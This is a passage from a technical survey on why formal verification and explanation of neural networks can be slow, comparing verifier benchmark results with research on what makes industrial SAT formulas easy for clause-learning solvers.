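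FAME's explanations are larger than VeriX+'s on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that they are consistently smaller. The comparison on digits is uncertain because VeriX+ averaged 180 pixels in its own paper and 280 in the FAME paper, for what appears to be the same fully connected network and radius. FAME's 224 is smaller than only the second figure.

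Exact search sometimes adds little. In the last row, Marabou took more than two minutes per image on the convolutional traffic-sign network and did not make the average explanation any smaller.

A larger test used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network from VNN-COMP with more than 4,000 ReLUs, at a radius of 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on every image it processed, but its repeated rounds of freeing pixels took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average because the bounds were too loose, whereas repeated rounds freed 476.

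The paper also gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which then tries to free more pixels one at a time. That step cannot shrink the set of freed pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images. By either figure, more than half of the image stays in the explanation, and it is not possible to tell how many of those pixels are needed without an exact solver.

The evidence that exact explainers succeed on trained networks is therefore weak. They succeed on very small networks but failed on ResNet-2B, which is small by the standards of VNN-COMP. However, that failure involved only one solver, Marabou. Boumazouza and colleagues note that Marabou runs only on CPUs, although competition results show how much GPUs help. None of these tools uses α,β-CROWN for its exact checks. If α,β-CROWN needed ten seconds per query, checking 1,024 pixels one by one would take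 almost three hours, which is slow but possible.

### Why explaining can be harder than proving robustness

Exact explanation tools are limited by how many solver calls they make and by how hard those calls can be. Each explanation query covers part of the region in the robustness query at the same radius, so it never has more free pixels, but the robustness query can still be easier. If the network is far from robust, a quick search often finds a counterexample, and if it is robust with a large margin, simple bounds may prove it.

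The deletion algorithm moves towards the boundary between these cases. In the three-feature example, the lowest possible score falls from 2.5 to 1.5 when the tool frees x1, and to 0.5 when it also frees x2. Freeing x3 as well would push it below zero. On a real image, the tool keeps freeing pixels until it can free no more, so its later queries tend to have small margins whatever the initial margin. Bassan and colleagues also observe that queries become harder as the explanation shrinks.

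An explanation also requires many proofs. When pixels are tested one by one on the fully connected digit network, an explanation of 180 pixels takes 180 counterexamples, one for each pixel kept, and 604 proofs, one for each pixel freed. A tool that was good only at finding violations, like the simplest entrants in VNN-COMP, could show which pixels must stay fixed but could not prove that any pixel can be freed.

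A timeout in the competition leaves an instance unsolved, but in the deletion algorithm the tool keeps the feature it was testing in the explanation and moves on. An explanation tool can therefore finish on every image even if many of its queries fail. A fair measure of success would count the queries that ended without an answer, or the features that an exact solver could still remove. Average explanation size and running time alone don't show either.

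### What makes the queries easier

Explanations are smaller and faster to compute when the radius is smaller. Bassan and colleagues varied the radius on the same digit network. At 0.012, the average explanation had 219 pixels and took 110 seconds. At 0.007, it had 59 pixels and took 53 seconds. Each pixel uses up less of the margin at a smaller radius, so the tool can free more pixels. The bounds are also tighter, which is probably why DeepPoly lost so little on the traffic signs at 0.5%.

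It also helps if few features matter. In the VeriX+ results, with the pixel order unchanged, switching to binary search cut the average time from 399 to 46 seconds on the convolutional digit network, where the explanation covers 13% of the image. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, where the explanation covers 58%, the time fell only from 358 to 292 seconds. Large batches of irrelevant pixels are much rarer in the second case.

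The original margin also limits how many features a tool can free. Wu and colleagues found that explanations on the fully connected digit network averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. This fits the idea that incorrect predictions have smaller margins, though the comparison doesn't measure margins directly.

Explanations are fast to compute when the input has few features. Bassan and colleagues also explained a sentence classifier from the safeNLP benchmark, whose inputs are lists of 30 numbers. The ordinary deletion algorithm took 0.7 seconds and kept about seven of the 30 numbers. Abstraction reduced the time only to 0.66 seconds, and they attribute this small improvement to the network having few nonlinear neurons.

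Related queries can share work, but the benefit depends on what they share. Reusing learned conflicts helped little in the traffic-sign test by Elsaleh and colleagues, because freeing a feature enlarges the region and earlier conflicts may no longer hold. FAME shares more, since a single calculation bounds the effect of freeing each feature. In the abstraction method, a small network can settle many of the features before the tool moves to a larger one. On traffic signs, a query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%.

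### What random forests make easier

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses a SAT solver to explain them. Boumazouza and colleagues list both random forests and neural networks as models for which even a minimal explanation is hard to compute. Despite this shared worst-case hardness, the structure of trees suits a solver better than that of neural networks.

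Each step in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold. If a forest compares a person's age only with 30 and 50, it treats all ages between those thresholds alike, and three cases cover every age. A logical formula can represent these cases exactly with a few true-or-false variables, and it can also encode the paths through the trees and the vote count. A SAT solver can work on this formula without approximating any real numbers.

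ReLU neurons also have two states, but they pass on real numbers, so their states don't determine the output. A verifier therefore has to combine its search with linear programs or bounds.

Trees also limit how many features an explanation needs. In a tree of depth 4, a path tests at most four features, and fixing those features fixes the tree's vote. In a forest with 11 such trees and two classes, fixing the features on the paths of six trees that agree guarantees the majority, so an explanation with at most 24 features always exists and can be found without a search. In the fully connected digit network, each neuron in the first layer can depend on all 784 pixels, so the architecture gives no comparable limit.

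These advantages don't make the problem easy in general. When some features are free, a tree may have several possible paths, and the solver has to decide whether enough trees can change their votes at the same time. The number of path combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Translating the forest into a Boolean formula lets a SAT solver work on the problem, but SAT is itself NP-hard, so the translation alone cannot explain why a solver would finish quickly.

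## What was learned from SAT solvers on industrial instances

SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true, is NP-complete, yet solvers routinely solve industrial formulas, which engineers generate when they test or verify hardware and software. Over about three decades, researchers have proposed several structures that might explain why these formulas are easy and measured them on thousands of examples, but nearly every proposal has drawn serious objections.

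*(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* (Buss, 2018) describes formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables as almost routine for solvers. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of tens of millions of variables. Random formulas are too hard for the same solvers at far smaller sizes. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) compared formulas from different origins. The random formulas from recent competitions were too difficult, so the study used older ones that its solver could finish in under five minutes.

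At a workshop described in the blog post *SAT Solvers* (2009), the verification researcher Ed Clarke and others made the stronger claim that their solvers easily handled every SAT instance that arises naturally. Whether this is true depends on what counts as natural. Recovering the input of a cryptographic hash function from its output is also a practical problem, but the resulting formulas are hard for SAT solvers, and Li and colleagues write that nobody knows why.

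### Clause learning on a short formula

The following formula of seven clauses has no solution:

- not a, or b
- not a, or c
- not b, or not c, or d
- not b, or not d
- a, or e
- a, or not e
- x, or y

Suppose the solver first guesses that x, y and a are true. The first two clauses then force b and c to be true, the third forces d to be true, and the fourth fails. This forcing is called unit propagation, and it applies whenever a clause has only one part left that could be true.

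An older solver would go back and try a as false, which also fails because e would have to be both true and false. It would then change y and later x, and hit the same two conflicts each time, six in total. A clause-learning solver looks for the cause of the first conflict. The values of x and y had nothing to do with it, so the solver adds the clause "not a" to the list. With a false, the last two clauses about e conflict without any guess, and the solver stops after two conflicts. If the search had started with 20 irrelevant variables that could take any values, the older method could have hit about two million conflicts, and clause learning would still have needed only two.

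The new clause comes from a rule called resolution, which takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, and combines them into a clause without that variable. The third and fourth clauses give "not b, or not c". Combining this with the second clause gives "not a, or not b", and combining that with the first gives "not a". Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, explain that solvers derive all their learned clauses this way. When a formula has no solution, the solver's run therefore amounts to a resolution proof, so its running time cannot be much shorter than the shortest such proof, whatever guesses it makes.

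This limit explains some well-known failures. The pigeonhole formula encodes the statement that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one in each, and every resolution proof that this is impossible has exponential length. Random formulas without a solution also almost always require exponentially long resolution proofs if their ratio of clauses to variables lies in a certain range. SAT is therefore not easy on average for these solvers, and industrial formulas must be easy because of some property that random ones lack.

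Short proofs alone would not explain why SAT solvers succeed on industrial formulas, because finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even when one exists, as Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*. An explanation has to cover both why these formulas have short proofs and why solvers find them.

### Backdoors and treewidth

In 2003, Williams, Gomes and Selman proposed that a few variables might determine how hard a formula is to solve. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if a fast algorithm, such as unit propagation, can solve the rest of the formula whatever values those variables take. In the seven-clause formula, the variable a is a strong backdoor by itself, because unit propagation finds a conflict whether a is true or false. A strong backdoor of k variables reduces the problem to at most 2^k runs of the fast algorithm. A weak backdoor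 needs only one assignment from which the fast algorithm finds a solution, so only satisfiable formulas have one.

Weak backdoors are often small relative to the formula. Zulkoski and colleagues found that they contained 3% of the variables on average in competition formulas from applications and 11% in random formulas. Earlier researchers had found about 1% in many industrial formulas. But 1% of a million variables is 10,000, and no solver could try all 2^10,000 assignments to them. Strong backdoors would be more informative about formulas without a solution, but Zulkoski and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute any useful limit on their size.

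They instead measured a variant of backdoors that allows for clause learning. A set of variables qualifies if a solver can settle the formula by guessing only those variables, while it learns clauses and restarts. These backdoors contained 35% of the variables in application formulas and 64% in random ones. The researchers found them by running a solver and collecting the variables behind the learned clauses that it needed for its answer, so the measurement depends on the run as well as on the formula. On 2,145 formulas from software testing, a solver that never restarted gave backdoors with 25% of the variables and took 18.1 seconds on average. When the same solver restarted after every conflict, these figures fell to 13% and 6.1 seconds.

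Treewidth measures how far a formula's graph is from being a tree. The graph has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph whose n nodes are all joined to each other has treewidth n − 1. If the treewidth is small, an algorithm can work through the graph piece by piece and store only the possible values of the variables where the pieces meet. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the formula but exponentially with the treewidth.

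There is an algorithm guaranteed to solve formulas of low treewidth quickly, but the guarantee rarely applies. Zulkoski and colleagues computed upper bounds on the treewidth of application formulas, which averaged 32% of the number of variables. Treewidths that high would make the algorithm impractical on a large formula, though the true values may be lower, since the researchers could not compute them exactly. Mull and colleagues add that this algorithm is not clause learning, so the guarantee would explain the speed of clause-learning solvers only if low treewidth also made them fast. They cite evidence that it does not.

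### Community structure

A community is a group of variables that share many clauses and share few with the rest of the formula. Modularity measures how well a graph divides into such groups. For each community, we take the fraction of all edges that lie inside it and subtract the fraction expected if the edges were rearranged at random without changing how many each node has. The modularity is the sum of these differences for the best division.

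For example, two triangles joined by a single edge have a modularity of about 0.36. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 edges and half of the edge ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (1/2)². Ten equal groups with no edges between them have a modularity of 0.9.

*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, by Ansótegui and colleagues, reported that most application formulas, unlike random ones, have high modularity, and that the clauses a solver learns gradually destroy this structure. *Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance*, by Newsham, Ganesh and colleagues (2014), reported that community structure correlates with solving time. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance*, Newsham (2015) concluded that community structure matters more than the ratio of clauses to variables, but called the explanation incomplete.

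Zulkoski and colleagues then compared the proposed structures on about 7,000 formulas. The table gives the adjusted R² of their statistical models, which is roughly the share of the variation in the logarithm of solving time that each model accounts for. Every model includes the numbers of variables and clauses. The rows cover different subsets of the formulas because some structures were too hard to compute.

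| Structure added to the model | Application formulas | Software-testing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| None except the clause-variable ratio | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Treewidth | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Communities and modularity | 0.06 | 0.86 |

On application formulas, none of these structures predicts much. The best combination of five features reached 0.29, leaving most of the variation unexplained. The high values for software testing are misleading because all of those formulas come from one program and their size alone gives 0.84. On the same 4,968 formulas, adding modularity raises this only to 0.86, and adding treewidth raises it to 0.91.

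Newsham and colleagues had found much stronger correlations between community structure and solving time. Zulkoski and colleagues point to two differences in method. They simplified the formulas before measuring them, and they analysed application, crafted and random formulas separately, whereas the earlier researchers had pooled them. Pooling can produce a correlation by itself, because if industrial formulas are modular and quick to solve while random ones are neither, modularity will correlate with solving time across the whole set even if it doesn't within either group.

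Mull and colleagues showed that SAT remains NP-hard even for formulas with very high modularity. One can take any hard formula and add a new variable x, along with the clause "x, or y, or z" for every pair of old variables y and z. All the variables now share clauses with each other, but setting x to true satisfies every new clause, so the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is. One can then make 100 copies of the new formula with separate variables. Each copy is its own community, with no clauses connecting it to the others, so the modularity is at least 0.99. Solving the combined formula still requires solving the original one.

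Mull and colleagues studied random formulas with built-in communities. Each clause lies inside one community with probability p, and otherwise its variables all come from different communities. With c communities, the expected modularity is at least p − 1/c. They proved that clause learning almost always takes exponential time on unsatisfiable formulas of this kind if the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables n and c grows more slowly than n^(1/10).

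The condition on c is restrictive, since n^(1/10) is only about 4 for a million variables. With so few communities, each one is a large random formula. Mull and colleagues report experiments in which formulas with many more communities also remained hard. They acknowledge that community structure could still shorten solving times without making them polynomial.

### Mergeability and nested communities

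Resolution usually makes clauses longer, which makes them less useful to a solver. Two three-part clauses normally combine into a four-part clause. If they also share a part, the result is shorter because that part appears only once. In the seven-clause formula, "a, or e" and "a, or not e" combine into "a". Zulkoski defines mergeability as the proportion of a formula's clauses that combine with such an overlap.

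Zulkoski tested mergeability experimentally, using a generator that starts from a given formula and varies its mergeability. Higher mergeability tended to go with shorter solving times, particularly for formulas without a solution. However, Singh and colleagues write that it is unclear whether industrial formulas consistently have high mergeability, and that there is little evidence connecting it with solver speed.

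Li and colleagues tried to repair community structure by dividing each community into smaller ones until further division no longer improves the modularity. This rules out Mull and colleagues' simplest counterexamples, because a large random formula can't fit inside a community if all the final communities are small. Li and colleagues expect industrial formulas to have such nested communities because people design hardware and software in modules made of smaller modules.

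The study computed 49 measures of this structure for 10,869 formulas. A statistical model based on these measures classified formulas by origin, such as verification or cryptography, with 99% accuracy. A second model predicted the logarithm of solving time with an R² of 0.83. The R² was 0.74 for verification formulas alone and 0.48 for cryptographic ones.

The figure of 0.83 is hard to compare with the 0.29 that Zulkoski and colleagues obtained for application formulas, because Li and colleagues pooled formulas of all origins and left out every formula that took more than 5,000 seconds or almost no time. Their model therefore never had to separate solved formulas from unsolved ones. Its most useful features also included mergeability and the ratio of clauses to variables, so nested communities don't explain the 0.83 on their own.

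Li and colleagues also generated formulas in which they could change one measure at a time. Increasing the size of the smallest communities from 15 to 20 variables raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level of nesting raised the time from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. But larger communities and extra levels also add variables, so part of the increase may come from the formula's size.

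Li and colleagues could not prove that formulas with good nested communities are easy. They did prove that strict limits on the edges between communities rule out large expanders, which are graphs with no sparsely connected parts. Known proofs that a formula is hard for resolution rely on expanders. Smaller expanders are still possible, and Li and colleagues constructed formulas that have favourable values on several of their measures but require proofs of more than polynomial length.

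### Proofdoors

Singh and colleagues based their 2026 proposal on how a solver reasons instead of on the formula's graph. Suppose a formula has no solution and we cut it into two parts. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second and mentions only variables that occur in both. If we cut the seven-clause formula after the fourth clause, the only shared variable is a, and the clause that the solver learned, "not a", is an interpolant.

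A proofdoor extends this to a sequence of cuts. Each interpolant must follow from the previous one and the next chunk of the formula, so a solver can work through the chunks in order and keep only a summary of the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula has a resolution proof of size proportional to n·3^(w+s)·k·c, where n is the number of variables, k the number of chunks and c the largest number of clauses in an interpolant. The term w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is the number of earlier interpolant clauses that each new one depends on. If w and s grow logarithmically with n, and k and c grow at most linearly, the proof has polynomial size.

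An idealised solver that always makes the right guesses can find this proof in polynomial time. The theorem covers formulas expressing that floating-point addition is commutative, even though their graphs are complicated. The cuts have to be well chosen, because bad ones can make the interpolants exponentially large.

Two months later, in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 766 hardware designs. For each design, they generated formulas for K from 1 to 100, each satisfiable if and only if an error can first occur after exactly K steps. The formulas grow with K, and they fitted curves to the solving times. They repeated the study with an older type of solver that doesn't learn clauses.

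| Growth of solving time with formula size | Families with clause learning | Families without |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

The labels describe the best-fitting curve over the sizes tested, and the time could grow differently beyond them. Even so, they show that a single industrial source produces both easy and hard families. Clause learning helps considerably, but 169 families scale linearly without it.

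The comparison also undermines the earlier explanations. The ratio of clauses to variables is similar in the linear and exponential families, and modularity is high in both. Treewidth doesn't distinguish them either, though descriptions of it differ. Zhang and colleagues describe it as small in all families, so an algorithm that exploited it would scale linearly on all of them, while Singh and colleagues cite the same type of formula as easy despite large width. Both descriptions could be true if a design's treewidth is large but doesn't grow with the number of steps.

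Proofdoors distinguish the linear families from the exponential ones better, although the evidence is incomplete. In the linear families for which the calculation finished, the interpolants usually stayed below a fixed size as the number of steps grew. In most of the exponential families, they grew exponentially. Zhang and colleagues calculated at most three interpolants at each cut, so they may have missed small proofdoors in the exponential families.

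They also checked whether the solver had in effect learned each interpolant before moving on to later steps. With interpolants from a standard tool, this happened perfectly in 102 of the 133 linear families that gave a result, compared with 7 of 18 exponential ones. With the strongest possible interpolants, the two groups hardly differed, at 41 of 48 and 3 of 4, though another 24 exponential families timed out. The case for proofdoors therefore rests mainly on the size of the interpolants.

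In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the clauses and the literals within them in the linear families, and occasionally swapped a variable with its negation. These changes don't alter the formula's graph, so its treewidth and modularity stay the same, but solving time rose by 738% on average. Of the 184 shuffled families with enough data, only 28% still had interpolants whose size grew linearly. These formulas are therefore easy partly because engineers' tools write them in an order that happens to suit the solver's rule for choosing variables.

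Solving time for one hardware design grew linearly for even numbers of steps and exponentially for odd ones, and proofdoor size followed the same pattern. The design and the encoding were identical in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

Moshe Vardi and Vijay Ganesh have both worked on this question for many years, and the hardware study they co-wrote with others still describes the gap between theory and practice as an open puzzle. Singh and colleagues write that no earlier parameter both matches real formulas and guarantees short proofs or a fast search for them. Mull and colleagues doubt that a single explanation will ever cover all industrial formulas, since some types are easy for known reasons that don't apply to others. Proofdoors are the most promising candidate so far, but the tests cover one application and leave out the polynomial families.

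### How well the comparison fits neural networks

In both SAT and neural network verification, some constructed instances are hard, while real ones are often easier. The networks that the hardness proofs build from formulas and graphs correspond to the pigeonhole formula in SAT. The evidence for SAT is stronger because researchers have proved exponential lower bounds for clause learning on specific formulas and have seen solvers fail on them, whereas the reductions for networks don't identify instances on which a given verifier must fail. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks encode Boolean formulas, is closer to the SAT experiments.

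Both fields also develop their solvers on shared benchmarks. SAT competitions have supplied much of the data on industrial formulas, as VNN-COMP has for verification, so researchers study instances that solver developers have already worked on. The shuffling experiment shows how narrowly a solver can be suited to its usual inputs. Verifiers may depend on similarly incidental details, such as their settings for a particular benchmark.

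Unstable neurons are the closest counterpart to a backdoor. Fixing each of them as active or inactive leaves a linear program, so they form a strong backdoor, with linear programming as the fast algorithm. Verifiers can find this set with little computation, whereas Zulkoski and colleagues could not compute a useful limit for strong backdoors in SAT formulas.

The backdoor objection also applies to neural networks, since even 1% of 100,000 neurons allows 2^1,000 combinations. The smallest backdoor can be much smaller than the set of unstable neurons, and its size depends on which fast algorithm is used. In the earlier four-neuron example, clipping made splitting unnecessary, so the smallest backdoor was empty even though two neurons were unstable.

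A more serious difference is where the instances come from. Li and colleagues trace the communities in industrial formulas to people designing systems in modules. People also design the architecture of a network, and convolutional layers connect each neuron to only a small part of the image. But training sets the weights, and nothing requires it to divide a network into loosely connected modules. In a fully connected network, every neuron in a layer depends on every neuron in the layer before. If we draw an edge between any two neurons that appear in the same equation, two neighbouring hidden layers of 50 neurons, followed by a third, form 100 nodes that are all joined to each other, so the treewidth is at least 99. Many of the weights may be too small to matter, but this graph doesn't show their size.

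Network queries are also numerical, with a margin and a perturbation radius that can take any value. A SAT clause is only true or false, so none of the structures proposed for formulas corresponds to the margin. Numerical reasoning can also avoid some of the obstacles that stop clause learning. For example, every resolution proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes without sharing is exponentially long. If we write the problem as inequalities, adding them up gives an immediate contradiction, because the pigeons need at least n + 1 places in total and the holes provide at most n.

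The leading verifiers rely on this kind of reasoning more than on learned clauses. α,β-CROWN mostly computes bounds, and it gained little from the extra conflicts that Davis and Wu supplied. It also settled more instances in the 2026 competition than NeuralSAT, whose search centres on clause learning. In the hardware study, by contrast, removing clause learning roughly halved the number of linear families. Explaining why solvers learn useful clauses would therefore account for only a small part of what verifiers do.

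Proofdoors may carry over better than communities, because a network is already divided into layers. If a verifier bounds every neuron in a layer and these bounds are enough to prove the property from there on, they are an interpolant, because they follow from the earlier layers, rule out a counterexample in the later ones and mention only that layer's neurons. They are also small, with two limits per neuron. But this applies only to properties that simple bounds can prove, and the difficult queries are those for which such bounds lose too much information. Zhang and colleagues tested only hardware formulas, so their results don't show whether trained networks have small summaries that are precise enough.

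SAT solvers have succeeded on a large class of practical instances for decades even though SAT is NP-complete, so neural network verifiers could plausibly do the same. This gives no reason to expect the same structure to be responsible in both cases. A structure can also correlate with speed without explaining it, as modularity did when researchers pooled easy industrial formulas with hard random ones. A correlation between the number of unstable neurons and verification time would be open to the same doubts if it came from a mixture of benchmarks, left out the timeouts or mostly reflected network size. The hardware study suggests comparing fast and slow queries from the same source instead, to check whether the proposed structure differs between them.

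## Experiments that change the network or the query and measure solver time

Most timing studies of verifiers keep the queries fixed and change the solver. Bunel and colleagues, for example, gave each of their methods the same properties, one processor core and, in most tests, two hours per property. They reported the number of cases separately from the average time per case. These studies rank solvers. Finding out what makes a query hard requires keeping the solver fixed and changing one feature of the network or the query. This is difficult because retraining a network changes its function, margins and unstable neurons all at once.

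### The gap between the first bound and the true worst case

The output of the four-neuron network from the explanation of branch and bound never exceeds −1, but the verifier's first upper limit is 0. The verifier can therefore prove immediately that the output stays below any value above 0. If the property requires the output to stay below −1 or some lower value, running the network once on the right input refutes it. The verifier has to split only if the required value lies between −1 and 0.

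This hard range is as wide as the error of the first bound. A query can fall inside it because its margin is small or because the bounds are loose. Experiments can change the margin alone by changing the required value, or the bounds alone by adding unstable neurons without altering the function. Changing the perturbation radius affects both, since a larger radius worsens the worst case and makes more neurons unstable.

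### Making stable neurons unstable

ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, loosens the bounds without changing the network's function. According to Ladner and colleagues, it takes a network and a property and turns stable neurons into unstable ones, producing an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify.

The four-neuron network shows one way to do this. The weighted input of its third neuron, z3, lies between 1 and 5, so the neuron is always on and returns z3. We can replace it with p − q + 3, where p = max(0, z3 − 3) and q = max(0, 3 − z3) are two new neurons. This expression always equals z3, so the network's output stays the same throughout the region. But z3 − 3 ranges from −2 to 2, so both new neurons are unstable and the verifier has to enclose each of them in a triangle. The best first limit on the output then rises from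 0 to 1 while the true maximum stays at −1, which makes the hard range twice as wide. Proving that the output stays below 0.5 now takes at least one split instead of none.

The ReluSplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP applies the tool to queries from four older benchmarks, including the aircraft networks and a set of digit classifiers. It has 20 properties, 104 networks and 120 instances, which would fit 20 original queries on four networks, plus five rewritten versions of each query. The rewritten queries have three times the time limit of the originals. The table shows the 2026 results.

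| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

Seven of these nine tools found all 24 counterexamples. One of the seven, SuperSimple, never splits a query. Searching for counterexamples only requires running the network and following its gradient, and the rewritten network returns the same outputs as the original. The number of proofs varied much more, from 9 to 96.

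An original network and its rewritten versions have the same margin for every property and radius, so if the rewritten versions take longer to verify, the smoothness of the function cannot by itself determine the solving time. The competition totals can't be used to calculate a slow-down factor, because they combine original and rewritten queries and count only whether a tool finished. The two strongest tools finished all 120 queries despite the extra instability.

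The instability that ReluSplitter adds is also artificial. In the example, p − q always equals z3 − 3, and a verifier that added this one equation to its relaxation would recover the old bound. Unstable neurons in a trained network may not come in pairs related by such a simple equation. The experiment is good evidence that unstable neurons can make a query harder, but it provides little evidence of how often they make ordinary queries hard.

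The opposite change is to remove stable neurons. In the original four-neuron network, the third neuron is always on and the fourth always off, so the output equals h1 + h2 − x1 − x2 − 3 and two ReLUs are enough to compute it. This halves the number of ReLUs, but a verifier already treats stable neurons as linear, so removing them can reduce the time per case but not the number of cases.

### Training networks to have stable neurons

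Researchers can also train a network to have more stable neurons, rather than rewrite a finished one. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to Xiao and colleagues, who added stability to the training objective in 2019. Other researchers replaced the ReLUs of stable neurons with linear functions. Duong and colleagues object that all these methods modify the network, so the verifier no longer checks the original one.

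Duong and colleagues' own method leaves the network unchanged and looks for stable neurons during the search. As in one of the clipping examples, a neuron that is unstable over the whole region can become stable once the verifier has fixed others as on or off, so the method recomputes which neurons are stable for each such partial pattern. On this view, the number of unstable neurons at the start is only an upper limit on the work, since each split may settle several neurons.

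*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a newer training method that rewards neurons for behaving consistently when the input changes slightly. In tests on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, its networks had more stable neurons and more proved properties than networks trained with other methods, and verification generally took less time. Under a 100-step gradient attack, they were about as accurate as networks from ordinary adversarial training. On one architecture, at a radius of 0.3, more than half of the neurons were stable, compared with almost none under the competing methods.

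This last network, the stable one, is also the exception to the results on time. The verifier left some of its properties unproved and took longer on average than on a network from ordinary adversarial training, because it quickly found that many of the ordinary network's properties were violated. A short average time can therefore mean either that a network is easy to prove robust or that it is easy to break, and a fair comparison has to separate these cases.

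The study also cannot isolate the effect of stability, because training for consistent neurons probably makes the output change less across the region, which would increase the margins too. ReluSplitter separates these effects by keeping the function fixed. But the training study uses realistic networks, and its results are consistent with ReluSplitter's.

### Certified training and the width of the network

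Certified training goes further by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective. The simplest version uses interval bound propagation, the crude method that gave an upper bound of 3 for the four-neuron network. Training penalises the network whenever these bounds fail to guarantee the right class. It therefore favours weights that make the bounds nearly exact, so a complete verifier has a smaller gap to close between the bounds and the true values.

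The six networks in Konstantin Kaulen's certified-training benchmark were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines an interval-bound objective with an adversarial one. The full results, given earlier with the competition, include pairs of networks that share the same data, radius and basic architecture but differ in layer width. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the wider network is slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but α,β-CROWN timed out on more than twice as many queries.

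Because some queries timed out, it is unclear which network is more robust. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0% of the test images on the standard network and 60.3% on the wide one. If both networks were robust on every image whose query timed out, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wide network could be more robust despite having fewer proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that Kaulen designed the benchmark around this problem, because better training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

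Width made almost no difference to the timeouts at 8/255, and a smaller difference on TinyImageNet. One possible reason is that training for a large radius puts so much weight on the interval bounds that extra neurons hardly loosen them, which would also fit the low accuracy of both networks at 8/255. The comparison covers only three pairs of networks and assumes the other training settings were the same within each pair.

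### One architecture, three training methods

The CORA benchmark, from the team behind the CORA verifier, comes closest to a controlled test of training. All nine of its networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The team trained them on three sets of images (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10) with three methods. These were standard training, which uses only individual images; training with interval bounds; and set-based training, which passes a whole set of perturbed images through the network at each step. Set-based training represents each set as a zonotope, a geometric shape that captures some dependencies between neurons.

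The benchmark has 60 properties and 180 instances, which is consistent with testing each property on all three networks for its data. The team set time limits averaging 30 seconds to encourage fast verification. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved the property in 25 instances, found counterexamples in 127 and left 28 unsettled.

These totals combine the training methods, so they cannot show which method makes verification easiest. Anyone could make that comparison from the raw results the organisers publish for each tool. If each method accounts for 60 instances, standard training can account for at most 60 of the 127 counterexamples, so at least 67 must come from networks that were trained for robustness but still had violations at the radii in this benchmark.

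Splitting also contributed very little. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 21 properties and found 126 counterexamples, and the two best tools settled only five more instances. SuperSimple may have failed to prove as many as 32 properties that hold, and branch and bound proved four of them within the time limit. Most instances in this benchmark were either easy to settle with a single round of bounds or a quick attack, or too hard for any tool in the time available.

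### Changing the perturbation radius

A counterexample within a small radius also lies within every larger one. As the radius grows, the answer to a robustness query can therefore change only once, from "holds" to "violated". Simple bounds tend to settle queries at radii well below that point, and attacks tend to settle queries at radii well above it. Near that point, the margin is close to zero, and we should expect the solver to take longest there.

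The experiments on neuron consistency support both the rise and the later fall in solver time as the radius grows. For networks from ordinary adversarial training, the researchers report that verifiability declines as the radius increases. At the largest radius they mention, 0.3, the verifier finished quickly on one such network because it found many violations. Locating the peak would require timing one solver on the same images at many radii and reporting proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately.

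The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP has roughly this design. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, who proposed it, chose three images for each of three networks and wrote a query for each image at each of five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). In 2026 α,β-CROWN left nine of the 45 queries open, the same number as there are at radius 1. The totals are therefore consistent with every property failing from radius 3 upwards and no tool being able to settle the queries at radius 1, but they don't show which queries remained open.

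Counterexamples were much harder to find on these networks than elsewhere in the competition. Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT only one, while α,β-CROWN found 36. The networks replace the ReLU with a function that returns only −1 or 1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. A query with a large radius is therefore easy only if the attack suits the network.

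A benchmark from Collins Aerospace also varies the perturbation radius, from 5% to 40%, and allows between 2 and 16 inputs to change. Its networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, so the set is too easy to show where solving time peaks.

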